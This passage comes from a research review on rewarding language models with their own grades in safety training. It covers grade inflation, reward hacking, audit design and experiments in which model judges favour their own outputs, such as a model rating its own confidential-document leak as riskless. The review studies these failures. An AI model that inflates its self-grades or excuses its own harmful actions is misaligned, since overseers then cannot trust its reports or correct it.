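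Mabe and West compared studies that differed in many ways, so their result can't prove that expecting a check improves ratings. In *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation*, Farh and Werbel (1985) tested this with a field experiment. They found that leniency depended on whether people believed their ratings might be checked against independent measures, and also on what the ratings were for.

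In the "bogus pipeline" procedure, researchers tell participants that a machine or a laboratory test can reveal the truth, then ask them questions that people tend to answer dishonestly. The test doesn't have to work, as long as participants believe it does. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, pooled 31 studies and found that the procedure reliably made answers less flattering. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

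A bogus pipeline, which leads people to believe that researchers can detect false answers, can also have a very small effect on what they admit. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley's *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity* combined 30 comparisons, covering more than 6,400 people, in which researchers asked about smoking. On average, the procedure raised admissions of smoking by only 0.05 standard deviations. The effect was 0.31 in the six comparisons that used a breath or saliva test to exclude non-smokers, and 0.02 in the other 24. Including non-smokers reduces the measured effect because they have nothing to admit.

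The same dilution would affect a model whose answers are nearly all safe. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, a remedy that turned all 90 false passes into flags would lower the pass rate only from 97.9% to 97.0%. The effect of such a remedy is better measured on the unsafe answers alone.

The threat also has to be convincing. A spoken explanation of the test had almost no effect on smokers' honesty (0.01), and a video had a modest one (0.22). Live demonstrations had the largest effects, at about 1, but these figures come from one study with only 36 people in its two demonstration groups.

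People who expect their self-ratings to be checked have less reason to exaggerate for money or for other people's good opinion, but they don't know themselves any better. A physician who sincerely believes that he disinfects his hands 93% of the time would give the same figure during a lie detector test.

### Criteria, comparisons and training

People who misjudge themselves out of ignorance need a different remedy. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found that training, explicit criteria, the type of criteria and the number of questions all affected how accurately language learners rated themselves. The language skill they rated, whether they rated themselves before or after the test, and the number of points on the rating scale made no significant difference. Telling people what to look for seems to matter more than redesigning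 the rating form.

Comparison with other people can serve a similar purpose, since people can't easily tell whether they are above average if they don't know the average. *Effects of context on the leniency, accuracy, and utility of self-appraisals* (1994) cites earlier research in which people who received comparison information rated themselves less leniently and more accurately.

Self-rating can work well when the criteria are concrete. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* (Castanelli, Woods and colleagues, 2024), 113 trainees and their supervisors separately rated how much supervision the trainee needed for a particular case. The scale's nine levels describe everyday decisions, such as whether the supervisor could leave for a brief coffee break (level 2) or be away from the hospital (level 8). The two sets of ratings correlated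 at .71, far above the .22 that Zell and Krizan list for medical skills, and trainees rated themselves lower on average than their supervisors did (6.1 against 6.8). The scale may not fully explain these results, because the study had no comparison group using a vaguer one, and trainees in this training system choose the cases and supervisors for their assessments.

Some of the weaker trainees still overrated themselves. Among trainees whose supervisors rated them below average, 26% rated themselves higher than the supervisor did, compared with 8% of the others. One trainee chose level 7, believing they had managed alone, while the supervisor remembered helping and chose level 3. Castanelli and colleagues explain this as trainees not knowing what they don't know, and a clear scale can't help trainees rate what they never noticed.

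Clear criteria do not remove the temptation to inflate scores either. The New York teachers had detailed scoring instructions and inflated scores anyway. They did so somewhat less in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more and made cheating harder. The 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple-choice, and it had less manipulation than similar exams but still some.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

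People already have their motives when they rate themselves, but a model can learn to inflate its grades during training. In a setup like Africa and Ting's, where the model's grade is its reward, a model that starts as a fair grader can become a lenient one. The inflation may also persist after the reward is removed, because training has changed the model's weights, whereas Hu and Connelly's participants described themselves more modestly once no job was at stake.

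Checks would also work differently on a model, because the bogus pipeline depends entirely on what people believe. Telling a model that someone will verify its grade only adds a sentence to its prompt, and we can't predict that sentence's effect from the human studies. But a real check that cuts the reward for inflated grades can affect training even if the model doesn't expect it, as long as checks are frequent enough and the penalty is large enough.

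Models are much easier to study than people, however. Researchers can train one copy with the grade as its reward and another without, and compare them. They can ask fresh copies the same question with and without a mention of stakes, so the order of the two versions can't affect the answers, as it did for job applicants. They can also audit far more grades than anyone could check by watching ward rounds. But asking the same model a thousand times only averages out random variation in its grades. Finding a mistake it makes every time takes an outside rater.

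## Theory: what happens to a grade once it is the reward

Some effects of using a grade as the reward can be calculated without training a model. Let q be the true quality of an answer, such as how safe it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g be the grade the model gives it. With a few assumptions about how g and q are related, researchers can calculate how much the answers improve, how far the grades drift from the truth and how strict an audit has to be. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for safety.

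### Keeping the best of sixteen answers

Suppose a model writes n answers to a request, grades them all and keeps the one with the highest grade. If grades and quality are jointly normal across the answers, with correlation r, an answer graded one standard deviation above average has an expected quality r standard deviations above average. The expected gain from keeping the top-graded answer is therefore

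$$r \times M_n$$

where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 16, $M_n$ is about 1.77, so a grade with r = .29 gains about 0.51 standard deviations. A perfect grade would gain the full 1.77, so r is the fraction of the possible gain that the grade delivers. (The .29 is the average for human self-ratings and compares different people, so here it only stands for a weak grade.) Writing more answers helps less and less. The gain is 0.30 with four answers, 0.51 with sixteen and 0.62 with 39.

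Even a grader that is not lenient on average greatly overrates the answers it selects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines a noise-to-signal ratio, $\sqrt{1/r^2 - 1}$, which is about 3.3 for r = .29. If the grade is quality plus independent error, the standard deviation of the error is then about 3.3 times that of quality. The highest of sixteen grades is on average 6.1 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and 5.6 of that is error.

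All this assumes that r stays the same as selection gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested this by using one reward model as the measure of true quality and optimising answers against another. With independent, normally distributed errors, true quality should rise whenever the grade does. In the experiments it rose at first and then fell. The paper attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the grader's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the grader may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The paper also describes a worse case, not expected from the models of the time, in which the policy actively manipulates the grader.

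According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The grades of the selected answers go up in all four cases, so someone who sees only the grades cannot tell which is happening.

Whether selecting for high grades improves quality depends largely on how common very large grading errors are. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the effect of keeping only answers graded above a very high threshold. If quality and error are both normally distributed, and quality varies more than error, the average quality of the kept answers continues to rise with the threshold, even though the correlation between grade and quality among them falls to zero. They also constructed an example in which very large errors are fairly common and occur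 mostly on bad answers. In one version of it, average quality is 1 before selection and about 0.0025 among answers graded above 20.

One common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the penalty is enough if errors in the reward are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough. If very large errors are too common, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while its true quality stays about the same as the starting model's.

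Self-grades usually have a maximum, such as 1 or 5, so enormous errors are impossible. This rules out the most dramatic failures, but errors can still depend on the answer's quality. If harmful answers that sound calm and responsible get the top grade, strong selection will favour them despite the limit.

### Inflation when the model writes its own reward

Africa and Ting consider a model whose written grade is its own reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that inflating the grade is strictly better than honest work if the model can always award itself 1 and honest work earns at most some amount below 1.

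The proof is short. Suppose a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. A policy that inflates at every step earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the most that any policy can earn. A policy that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible earns at most $R + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least 1 − R, which is positive. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.8, for example, inflating earns 10 and one honest step reduces that to at most 9.8.

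The second condition often fails for safety. A plain refusal of a harmful request is perfectly safe, so a model can honestly grade it 1 and has nothing to gain by inflating the grade. But a harmful answer that the model grades 1 earns the same reward, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the refusal. Training on such a reward can therefore fail to make a model safer even where the lemma does not apply.

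The first condition fails in SDGO, where the reward acts only on the answer. A model trained that way may learn to produce answers that it grades too highly, but the lemma does not prove that it will.

The lemma also describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so a model that never gives a bad answer full marks has no inflation to reinforce. A KL penalty slows inflation further. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

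If a model honestly grades its mediocre answers 0.5 nine times out of ten and inflates the grade to 1 the tenth time, the best policy under a penalty of strength β = 0.5 inflates 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, it inflates 94% of the time. A strong penalty limits inflation, but it also limits how much the model can learn from an accurate grade. Africa and Ting trained two small models to test the lemma's prediction, and the grades did inflate.

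### The gap between passing and being right

When the grade is a simple pass or fail, the judge–truth gap has an exact formula. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives it for judges that see an answer but no answer key. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the false-pass rate and m the false-reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, and subtracting a gives

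$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

Zhou's figures for a small Qwen model on school maths, before training, fit the formula. The model's accuracy was .209. As a judge, it had a false-pass rate of .651 and passed about .964 of the correct answers, so m, the share of correct answers it failed, is about .036. The formula then gives a gap of .791 × .651 − .209 × .036, or about .507. The published pass rate of .716 minus the accuracy is also .507.

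No judge can pass more than 100% of the answers, so f cannot exceed 1 and the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, which is .791 here. Because this bound holds for any judge, it is not falsifiable, although Zhou calls it that. The prediction that training will push the gap close to the bound is falsifiable, and it held in Zhou's main experiment, where the gap reached .735.

The bound allows many undeserved passes for a weak model and few for an accurate one. This is easy to misread when applied to safety, because most models answer most requests safely. The table compares Zhou's figures with the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe.

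| Case | Correct or safe | False-pass rate | False-reject rate | Gap (points) | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's maths answers before training | 20.9% | 65.1% | 3.6% | +50.7 | 79.1 |
| 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe | 99.0% | 90% | 2% | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| The same, with the ten flagged unsafe answers replaced by safe ones | 99.1% | 100% | 2% | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 answers, 100 unsafe, all passed | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | +1.0 | 1.0 |

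In the last row, the judge passes everything, yet the gap is still only one point. In the third row, training has removed every unsafe answer the judge could catch, so the judge misses all that remain, yet the gap is unchanged. A team that monitored only the average gap would see nothing wrong in either case.

### Whether training removes the unsafe answers

A judge with a 90% false-pass rate still gives safe answers a slight advantage, since it passes 98% of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such a small advantage is enough. They studied the kind of training that SDGO uses. Let u be the probability that the model's answer to a request is unsafe. (Their own experiments concern programming, where u is the probability of a wrong answer.) In their model, u changes at the rate

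$$-\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, u^2 (1-u)^2$$

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts and J is the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. Everything else in the formula is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out eventually, and if it is below zero, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and the switch occurred around J = 0, as predicted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, likewise finds that J scales the training signal.

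In the example, J is .98 − .90 = .08. If each request has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, the formula predicts that unsafe answers will disappear about 18 times more slowly than with a perfect judge. This agrees with the result on selection, because one-eighteenth, or .056, is the correlation between this judge's verdicts and the truth. A weak grade whose correlation with the truth is r gives a fraction r of the benefit of a perfect grade, both in selection and, at first, in training.

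The prediction that unsafe answers will die out assumes that all of them are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that the judge always flags the ten menacing ones, always passes the ninety calm ones, and flags 2% of safe answers at random. The calm unsafe answers pass more often than the average answer, so training makes them more common from the start. The total number of unsafe answers still falls at first, because the menacing ones disappear faster than the calm ones increase. Once the menacing ones are gone, J is .98 − 1 = −.02, and the total starts to rise. A team that checked true safety early in training would see an improvement and might stop checking.

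*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found something like this unevenness in programming, where automated tests were the judge. The tests were too lenient but had a positive J, and, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts, wrong programs did not become more common in any of the three model families. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable set of tasks, and this was not visible in the averages. A safety judge could easily have similar weak spots, though neither the tests nor the bugs in this study concerned safety. Rad and colleagues also note that J may drift as the policy and the judge change together, which is always possible when they are the same model.

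### Judges that answer first and judges that vote

Zhou proposes that the judge work out its own answer before considering the one it is grading, and pass only an exact match. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If the judge would solve a share s of the problems the policy got wrong, its false-pass rate is at most 1 − s. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of problems, which gives a limit of about 7%.

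The limit can also be used to test whether a judge is working independently. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the solution before scoring, it passed 71.9% of wrong answers. An independent solver of that ability could not pass more than 7%, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced it.

For a self-grade, s may be much lower than the model's overall accuracy, because the relevant problems are the ones it has just got wrong. Zhou's policy answered in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so the same model could correct many of its mistakes when allowed to reason. A model that already reasons as well as it can may repeat its mistakes when it grades itself. Two safe answers to the same request also rarely match word for word, so the judge would have to commit to something else, such as a list of what a safe answer must leave out. Zhou suggests criteria of this kind for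 open-ended answers but leaves them to future work.

Requiring several judges to agree, another popular idea, helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each pass half of the unsafe answers and their errors are independent, 12.5% of those answers get past all three. But suppose half of the unsafe answers sound responsible, and each judge passes these 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, with errors otherwise independent. Each judge still passes half overall, but 36.5% get past all three. If training makes every unsafe answer sound responsible, 73% do.

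Zhou proves the general version. Let $f_i(s)$ be the probability that judge i passes a bad answer with plausibility s (a different s from the one above). If plausibility raises every judge's pass rate, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

$$E\big[f_1(s) f_2(s) f_3(s)\big] \ge E[f_1(s)] \, E[f_2(s)] \, E[f_3(s)]$$

where E is the average over bad answers. Majority votes and other rules in which an extra pass can only help an answer have the same weakness. Answers plausible enough to fool every judge will pass under any of them.

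Extra judges are still useful if nobody trains against them. In the example, they reduce the false-pass rate from 50% to 36.5%. The proof covers only judges that respond to the same surface impression, so a judge that runs the code or looks up the chemistry could catch what the others miss. Shared blind spots are a concern for safety classifiers, since Llama-Guard-3 and Jev missed many of the same harmful answers.

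### When judging is easier than doing

A grade can be badly inflated and still useful. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure usefulness by the "generation–verification gap", the average quality of a model's answers after it filters them by its own grades minus their average quality before. If w is the weight that the filter gives an answer (1 for keep and 0 for discard, say), the gap is

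$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, q)}{E[w]}$$

so it is positive whenever the weights and quality are positively correlated. Zhou's judge, which passed 72% of answers when only 21% were correct, does fairly well by this measure. Keeping only what it passes raises accuracy from 20.9% to 28.1%. In the example with rare harm, as before, filtering barely lowers the share of unsafe answers.

A model can learn from grades it gave itself even though they add no new information. Huang and colleagues argue that this is possible because the model already has information that it cannot easily use while writing. A model builds an answer one token at a time, and finding its most likely answer can require an impossibly long search, but calculating how likely a finished answer is takes very little computation. Training on its own grades "sharpens" the model, in their term, by moving probability towards answers that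 it would rate highly once they were written.

This works only where judging really is easier. Song and colleagues tested it on open models released up to 2024. On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. In 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of under 9%, but the smaller versions gained nothing. They could not even check reliably. (All the models were lenient on school maths. When asked for a score from 1 to 10, they gave 10 more often than any other score.)

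Safety probably includes tasks of both kinds. Recognising that a request for help with a break-in is harmful seems easier than refusing it gracefully, which fits Ding and colleagues' results with disguised requests. But a model that has wrongly learned that two cleaning products are safe to mix will recommend mixing them and then grade that advice as safe. This error is like the ones on trivia questions, and the self-grade doesn't help correct it.

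Even where self-grades help, the benefit runs out. In Song and colleagues' maths experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at about the same speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues suggest that models may reject correct but unusual answers and settle on wrong ones.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds of training, but its definition of success is weak. The reward is the model's own log-probability, and a round fails only if the model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. A model that has learned to give a harmful answer a probability of 95% therefore counts as a success.

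*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a related reward, given to an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers. In one version of the paper's mathematical model, an answer's share $p_i$ grows at a relative rate of $p_i - S$, where S is the sum of all the squared shares. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, a safe one 35% and a third one 25%. S is .345, so the harmful answer grows at a rate of .055 and the safe one at .005. S soon exceeds the safe answer's share, which then shrinks towards zero. The paper shows that an exploration bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the safe answer from disappearing but can never make it the most common.

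### How strict an audit has to be

If a rewarded grade tends to rise, an obvious remedy is to check some grades and penalise the inflated ones. As an illustration, suppose the model receives its own grade g as its reward, and with probability p an outside rater measures the true quality q and subtracts λ(g − q)². The number λ sets how harsh the penalty is. The expected reward is

$$g - p\lambda(g-q)^2$$

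Its slope with respect to g is 1 − 2pλ(g − q), which is zero at

$$g = q + \frac{1}{2p\lambda}$$

With one answer in ten audited (p = 0.1) and λ = 50, the grade that earns the model the most reward is 0.1 above the truth. Halving that inflation takes twice as many audits or twice the penalty. If the team audits only one answer in a hundred and keeps λ at 50, the most rewarding inflation is a full point, so on a scale from 0 to 1 every answer gets full marks.

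Suppose a model grades each answer 0.1 above its true quality, on a scale that stops at 1. Answers with a true quality below 0.9 are still ranked correctly, because their grades all rise by the same amount. But every answer above 0.9 gets a 1, so the grade can't support a decision that depends on telling 0.92 from 0.99.

Random errors by the auditor that the model cannot predict lower the model's reward but leave the best grade unchanged. Predictable errors shift the best grade by the size of the error. If the auditor overrates calm-sounding harmful answers by 0.5, the best grade for such an answer is 0.6 above the truth instead of 0.1, and the audit teaches the model to repeat the auditor's mistake. The grade may also matter to the model for reasons outside the formula. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades to influence whether its developer deploys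 it. If this made each point of grade worth twice as much to the model, the best inflation would double to 0.2.

Rewarding accurate grades instead of high ones, with a reward of −(g − q)², removes the motive for inflation but also removes any incentive to write safe answers. A model that writes a safe answer and grades it 1 earns zero, the highest possible reward, and so does a model that writes a dangerous answer and grades it 0.

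Such a reward can favour harmful answers. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being safe (q = 1) and is otherwise harmful (q = 0), and the model cannot tell which. Its best grade is 0.8, which loses 0.16 on average, while a certainly harmful answer graded 0 loses nothing. A strict penalty causes the same problem in the audit scheme above. With p = 0.1 and λ = 50, an answer with an 80% chance of being safe earns the same average reward as a certainly harmful one, and an answer with a 70% chance earns less. Cutting λ to 10 removes this preference for certain harm, but the inflation that maximises the model's reward then rises to 0.5.

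Rewarding the model directly for the measured quality of its audited answers, as well as penalising inaccurate grades, would again give it an incentive to be safe. That incentive would come from the outside rater's measurements, and the self-grade would mainly help estimate the safety of unaudited answers.

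## Experiments on models judging their own work against others'

The calculations so far take a grader's errors as given. Researchers have also measured those errors by having models judge finished work, some of it their own. The researchers didn't train the models on the verdicts, so the results show how models grade their own work when the grades aren't rewarded. The models judged answers, code and actions they could read, which is a different task from describing their own dispositions.

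Most of these experiments test for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output over others'. The first results looked alarming, but much of the effect disappeared in later, better-designed experiments.

### Models that recognised their own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without saying who had written which. When asked which summary was better, all three models tended to choose their own. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy on this task above 90%, and the versions that recognised their own summaries best also favoured them most.

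This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The bigger problem is that a better model should prefer its own answers. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, a fair judge would choose GPT-4's most of the time, and GPT-4 would look biased for making the same choices.

Panickssery and colleagues measured how often each model preferred its own summaries to another model's. For each pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%, so at least one model must have been overrating itself. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries 70% of the time and Llama 2 preferred its own 50% of the time, they couldn't both be right. But this doesn't show which model was wrong, or about which summaries. The verdicts were also noisy. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 changed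 its choice 89% of the time, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

### Tasks with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and programming tasks, for which the right answer is known. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. For the strongest models, the figure was between 81% and 89% on the exam questions and programming tasks.

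These percentages are weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that has the correct answer in 96 of every 100 such pairs can vote for itself every time and be right in 96% of those votes. Cases where the model is wrong and its rival is right are a better test. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on the exam questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

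Clear criteria seem to help people rate themselves, so they might help models too. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. They measured how often each model wrongly passed its own failed outputs, then divided that rate by how often it wrongly passed failed outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions like the comma rule, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

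On a programming benchmark, where each criterion was a test the code had to pass, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were right. Difficulty may explain part of this, since the tests that GPT-5's code fails are probably hard to judge no matter who wrote the code. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 is not adjusted for it.

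Another experiment used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, and took the majority vote of five models as the reference. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about referring patients to emergency care than on criteria about accuracy, which is a bad sign for safety grading. But five of the twelve judges marked their own failures as passes less often than they did for unrelated models, so although self-preference is common, a developer can't assume that a particular model has it.

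### Outside verdicts and other models' mistakes

Because many tasks have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a "gold judgment" instead, the majority verdict of a panel of three models that were not competing. It measured bias as the share of comparisons in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which the panel chose the judge's answer. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a similar-sized Llama model 52.3% of the time, and the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Although Qwen chose its own answers more than half the time, it slightly underrated them relative to the panel.

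By this measure, the bias was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The panel isn't accurate enough to measure differences as small as 2.1 points reliably. On 100 samples, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, and the win rate it gave one of the models differed from theirs by 3 points.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in large models, while Chen, Wei and colleagues found that large models defended their mistakes more often. These findings can both be true, because the first study's measure averages over all answers and the second's covers only answers that should lose. The judge–truth gap and the false-pass rate differ in the same way, and the false-pass rate matters more for safety.

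A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. If so, it should be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier studies with a control. Wherever the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with another model's answer that had lost to the same rival. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

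Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries, the effect reversed. For one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49% and other models' inferior summaries 67%, though this comparison covers only 59 summaries. Some large models still favoured themselves. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers.

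This is a large correction to the claim that models favour themselves, but it matters less for a self-grade used in training. A model that grades itself sees only its own answers, and a wrong answer that passes is rewarded whether the judge was partial or incompetent. The correction matters more for choosing a remedy, because if the main problem is incompetence, a different judge of the same ability will probably pass about as many wrong answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tries hiding a text's authorship, which can address only partiality.

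### Different judges for the same answer

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models, in 9,312 comparisons where no judge saw its own answers. It compared all four judges' support for the same family's answers and found that judges favoured their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest.

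Familiarity may explain much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's text about twice the probability it gave tokens in other text, and accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Answer order was a larger problem than family, since swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

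Recent and much stronger models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and all eight showed this bias. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

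Preferring their own answers doesn't prove that the models recognised them. A model that favours thorough medical advice will write thorough answers and then rank thorough answers highly. That explanation is no less worrying for safety, because a model with a mistaken idea of what is safe would apply it both when answering and when grading.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it was trained with the model whose writing it reads. The paper used pairs of models trained together, in which one describes another model's internal activity in words and its partner reads the description. The judge had to pick a true account of a conversation from among false ones, using only the description. For Qwen, a judge from a different model family, which had never trained with the writer, did no worse than the partner. For Gemma,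 the partner did better when the true account kept its original wording. The experiment measured how well a judge understands the writer's descriptions, not whether it favours them, so it is only weak evidence about self-preference.

### When the action is in the model's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges the same action differently when it appears in the model's own turn of a conversation rather than the user's. They call such a difference self-attribution bias. Unlike self-preference, it involves no rival answer, because only the presentation of the action changes.

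The experiments tested ten models in three arrangements. In the baseline, the user presents an action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the "same-turn" arrangement, the model produces the action and rates it in one response. In the "previous-turn" arrangement, the model produces the action in an earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how correct the patches were. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same turn, and 0.92 when the patch was in the model's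 previous turn.

Discrimination fell because the change raised the scores of faulty patches more than those of working ones. Unlike uniform leniency, this error doesn't cancel out when training compares a model's answers with one another.

Another experiment was closer to safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that posed as maintainers' notes and asked for insecure changes. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every approval was a false pass. In one setting, models approved these patches five times as often when the patches were in their own turn. (No approval rate can exceed 100%, so the baseline rate there was at most 20%.)

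The models also rated the risk of actions taken with email and other software. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 gave leaking confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the action was its own. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch into the judge's own turn, the bias was much weaker and often absent. The effect therefore depends largely on the model having written the patch itself, and not only on where the patch appears. A developer who tests a safety monitor on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere could miss the problem, because the AUROC on such examples stayed at 0.99 in both arrangements that produced the bias.

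Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce models' bias toward their own work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer had no consistent effect on its bias when it rated harmful code. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to defend wrong answers, especially in maths. But Roytburg and colleagues found that this benefit was inconsistent under their stricter control, and that some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning.

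The scenarios were short and artificial, and only the software patches came with an objective measure of quality. The effect also varied. When Khullar and colleagues falsely presented essays on ethical questions as the models' own work, seven of the ten models rated the essays as more harmful on average.

These setups still resemble real training methods. In Africa and Ting's setup, the model writes its grade right after its answer, and in Constitutional AI the request for a critique follows the model's answer in the same conversation. A self-grade obtained either way may be too lenient even before it is used in training.

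Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no such leniency in a related task. Models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing everything in capitals, and then accepted or rejected a correction that a program had confirmed to be good. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections when they decided in the same conversation where they had written the draft, and other models seeing the draft for the first time rejected 20.4%. With only 85 drafts, the difference could easily be chance.

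Accepting a correction is also easier than finding a fault, because the correction points to the problem. A model that overrates its draft can still agree that a change improves it. The comparison is hard to interpret because the other models differed in strictness. Those judging Llama's drafts rejected 43.6% of the corrections, while those judging GPT-4o-mini's drafts rejected 8.8%.

### Does it matter who the model thinks wrote it?

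Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written an insecure patch changed its rating far less than placing the patch in the model's own turn. In the baseline arrangement, their prompts attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, and a given model's average ratings were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. If self-attribution bias came from models going easy on work they believe is theirs, telling a model that it wrote the patch should have had an effect similar to placing the patch in its turn.

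Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labelling work as the judge's own or another model's does affect the judge's ratings. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence on a seven-point scale. The models had recognisable tastes, since a simple statistical classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection about half the time.

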